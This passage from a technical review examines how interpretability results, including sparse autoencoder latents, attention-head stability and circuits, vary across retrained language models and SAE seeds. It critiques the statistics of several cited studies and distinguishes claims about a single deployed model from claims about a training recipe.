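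*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a higher failure rate. Of eight language models that differed only in starting weights and data order, five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. According to the paper, a collapsed model can look more legible because its weights show more clearly which inputs drive each unit. A good interpretability score from a single run could therefore result from failed training, so a researcher should check the model's quality before interpreting it.

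Even successful runs differ more on some text than on other text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size. Early in training, the seeds' predictions moved apart even as every model improved. The larger models later became more alike, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the trained models disagreed more than untrained ones, which all give nearly equal probability to every token. The variance between models can therefore be low on average but large on the rare subjects that many interpretability studies examine.

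### Circuits and attention heads after retraining

Retrained models can share broad structure but differ in their components. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines how the starting weights affect which of three competing circuits wins in a three-layer transformer with enough capacity for all three. Repeated searches of one trained copy would find only the circuit that won in that copy.

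In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently attention heads reappear across training runs. They trained 26 architectures, with 50 runs for each small one and five for each version of GPT-2 small. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its attention weights on a prompt and those of every head in the same layer of another run. They averaged these similarities over prompts, kept the highest one for each of the other runs, and averaged those highest values over the runs.

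In one eight-layer model, average head stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In the deeper layers, unstable heads were more important to the model's function than stable heads in the same layer. A circuit researcher therefore can't assume that the parts that vary between runs are unimportant, even though the unstable SAE latents in GPT-2 contributed little to reconstruction.

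The score of 0.70 may be less reassuring than it looks. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads get a positive cosine. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far and a head that attends only to the current token have a cosine of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops as prompts get longer and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. The lower cosine between unrelated heads on longer prompts could explain part of the drop.

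Bali and colleagues also found that weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. As with SAEs, variation depends on the training recipe, so variance measured in one model family may not apply to another.

### One SAE on several retrained models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one Pythia-70M seed and applied it to eight others. From the third layer on, the SAE's explained variance was negative, worse than always returning the average activation. This is expected because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. McCann found the rotation that best aligned each model's activations with the original model's on the same text. After rotation, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

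The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a much smaller transformer from the same study, SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A similar mean and covariance across two sets of activations may therefore be enough for good reconstruction.

The latents' firing patterns are more informative. After rotation, the average correlation between a latent's values on the two models' activations was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. The same SAE processes both models, so SAE seeds don't contribute to the shortfall from a perfect correlation. The shortfall comes from the models, or from differences that a rotation can't correct.

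McCann also reports that SAEs trained separately on models with different seeds have decoder directions with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, even without first rotating them into alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, which should leave the cosines near the null. The cosines could be high because the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved little during training, which used at most about 65,000 tokens. They are therefore poor evidence that different models learn the same features.

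### PhysSAE

Varying both the model and the SAE takes little compute when the models are small physics networks. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied networks trained to satisfy differential equations, such as the heat equation. They trained three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs on each network. The 18 networks and 54 SAEs took 1.2 hours in total on one graphics card.

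SAEs trained on the same network had little in common. The mean matched cosine was between 0.331 and 0.371 for every equation, and fewer than 2 percent of matched pairs exceeded 0.7. Each dictionary has 512 directions in 128 dimensions, so two random dictionaries would have a mean matched cosine of about 0.25. The observed average of 0.353 is much closer to that chance level than to a perfect match of 1.

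Patil and colleagues argue that the latents' causal effects are nevertheless stably localised. They remove a latent's contribution from the last hidden layer and find the smallest share of the space-time grid that contains 80 percent of the resulting change in output. The average share ranges from 0.165 for the heat equation to 0.476 for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes the separation of materials. They report that the share's standard deviation across network seeds is below 0.05 for four of the six equations.

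The published results don't establish this. The table that Patil and colleagues cite gives standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, apparently across physical quantities as well as seeds, so a reader can't isolate the variation between networks. The study has 18 networks but only three per equation. If the true standard deviation were 0.3, an estimate of 0.05 from three runs would still fall within the 95 percent range. The published algorithm also computes the causal scores from only the first SAE on each network, so the other 36 SAEs don't contribute to those scores.

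Even a stable score might provide little information about the networks. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so removing a latent changes the output at each point by the latent's activation there times a constant. The latent's causal footprint is therefore its firing pattern scaled by that constant. SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty could have similarly concentrated firing patterns whatever the networks have learned.

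A control with other latents of similar average activation should help settle this, but the paper interprets the sign of the result inconsistently. It defines a negative value to mean that the chosen latent has a more concentrated effect than the controls. The values are negative for only two of the six equations and average +0.032, yet the paper counts positive values as successes.

The strongest correlation between any latent and a physical quantity is better evidence of stability. It averaged between 0.675 and 0.943, with standard deviations of 0.008 to 0.052 across network seeds. Each network's dictionary contained some latent that tracked a physical quantity fairly well, though which latent did so may have differed between networks. The highest average came from networks whose solutions were about 95 percent wrong, so here too a clear interpretation did not mean that training had succeeded.

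With causal scores for all 54 SAEs, Patil and colleagues could separate the two sources of variance. The variance between SAEs on the same network estimates τ_S², and the variance between the networks' averages estimates τ_M² + τ_S²/3. Suppose the three networks for one equation average 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, and the standard deviation between SAEs on one network is 0.03. The variance of the averages is 0.0016, and SAE variation accounts for 0.03²/3 = 0.0003 of it. The remaining 0.0013 estimates τ_M², which gives a standard deviation of 0.036 between networks.

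### When one model is the right target

A company that deploys a model gives every user the same weights. An auditor checking those weights for a hidden rule needs only an artifact claim and doesn't need to know what another training run would have produced.

Unlike the model under study, the SAE is only a measuring instrument for the auditor. If another SAE trained on the same model would have produced a different result, the difference is measurement error.

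| Object of the claim | Model run | SAE run | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| This SAE | Fixed | Fixed | Vary |
| This language model | Fixed | Vary | Vary |
| The training recipe | Vary | Vary | Vary |

In the invented example at the start, the model term drops out when the claim is about the deployed model, so the half-width is 0.020 with one SAE and 0.0065 with ten. The interval that was six times too narrow for a claim about the recipe is correct for a claim about the model, and the auditor can obtain it without retraining the model.

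How many trained models a study needs depends on how its findings will be used. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A hospital that wants to know how its diagnostic model reaches its answers can study that model alone. A biologist who treats a circuit in the model as an explanation of the disease needs to know whether retrained models contain the same circuit, since it might reflect the training run rather than the biology.

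An artifact claim also stops applying when the weights change. McCann trained an SAE on an early checkpoint of one Pythia-70M run, where it explained 0.91 of the variance. On the final checkpoint of the same run, its explained variance was −0.86, or 0.73 after rotation. This case is extreme because 98 percent of the training steps came between the two checkpoints, and a small update to a deployed model should change much less. The developer can measure the effect by applying the old SAE to the updated model before relying on the earlier audit.
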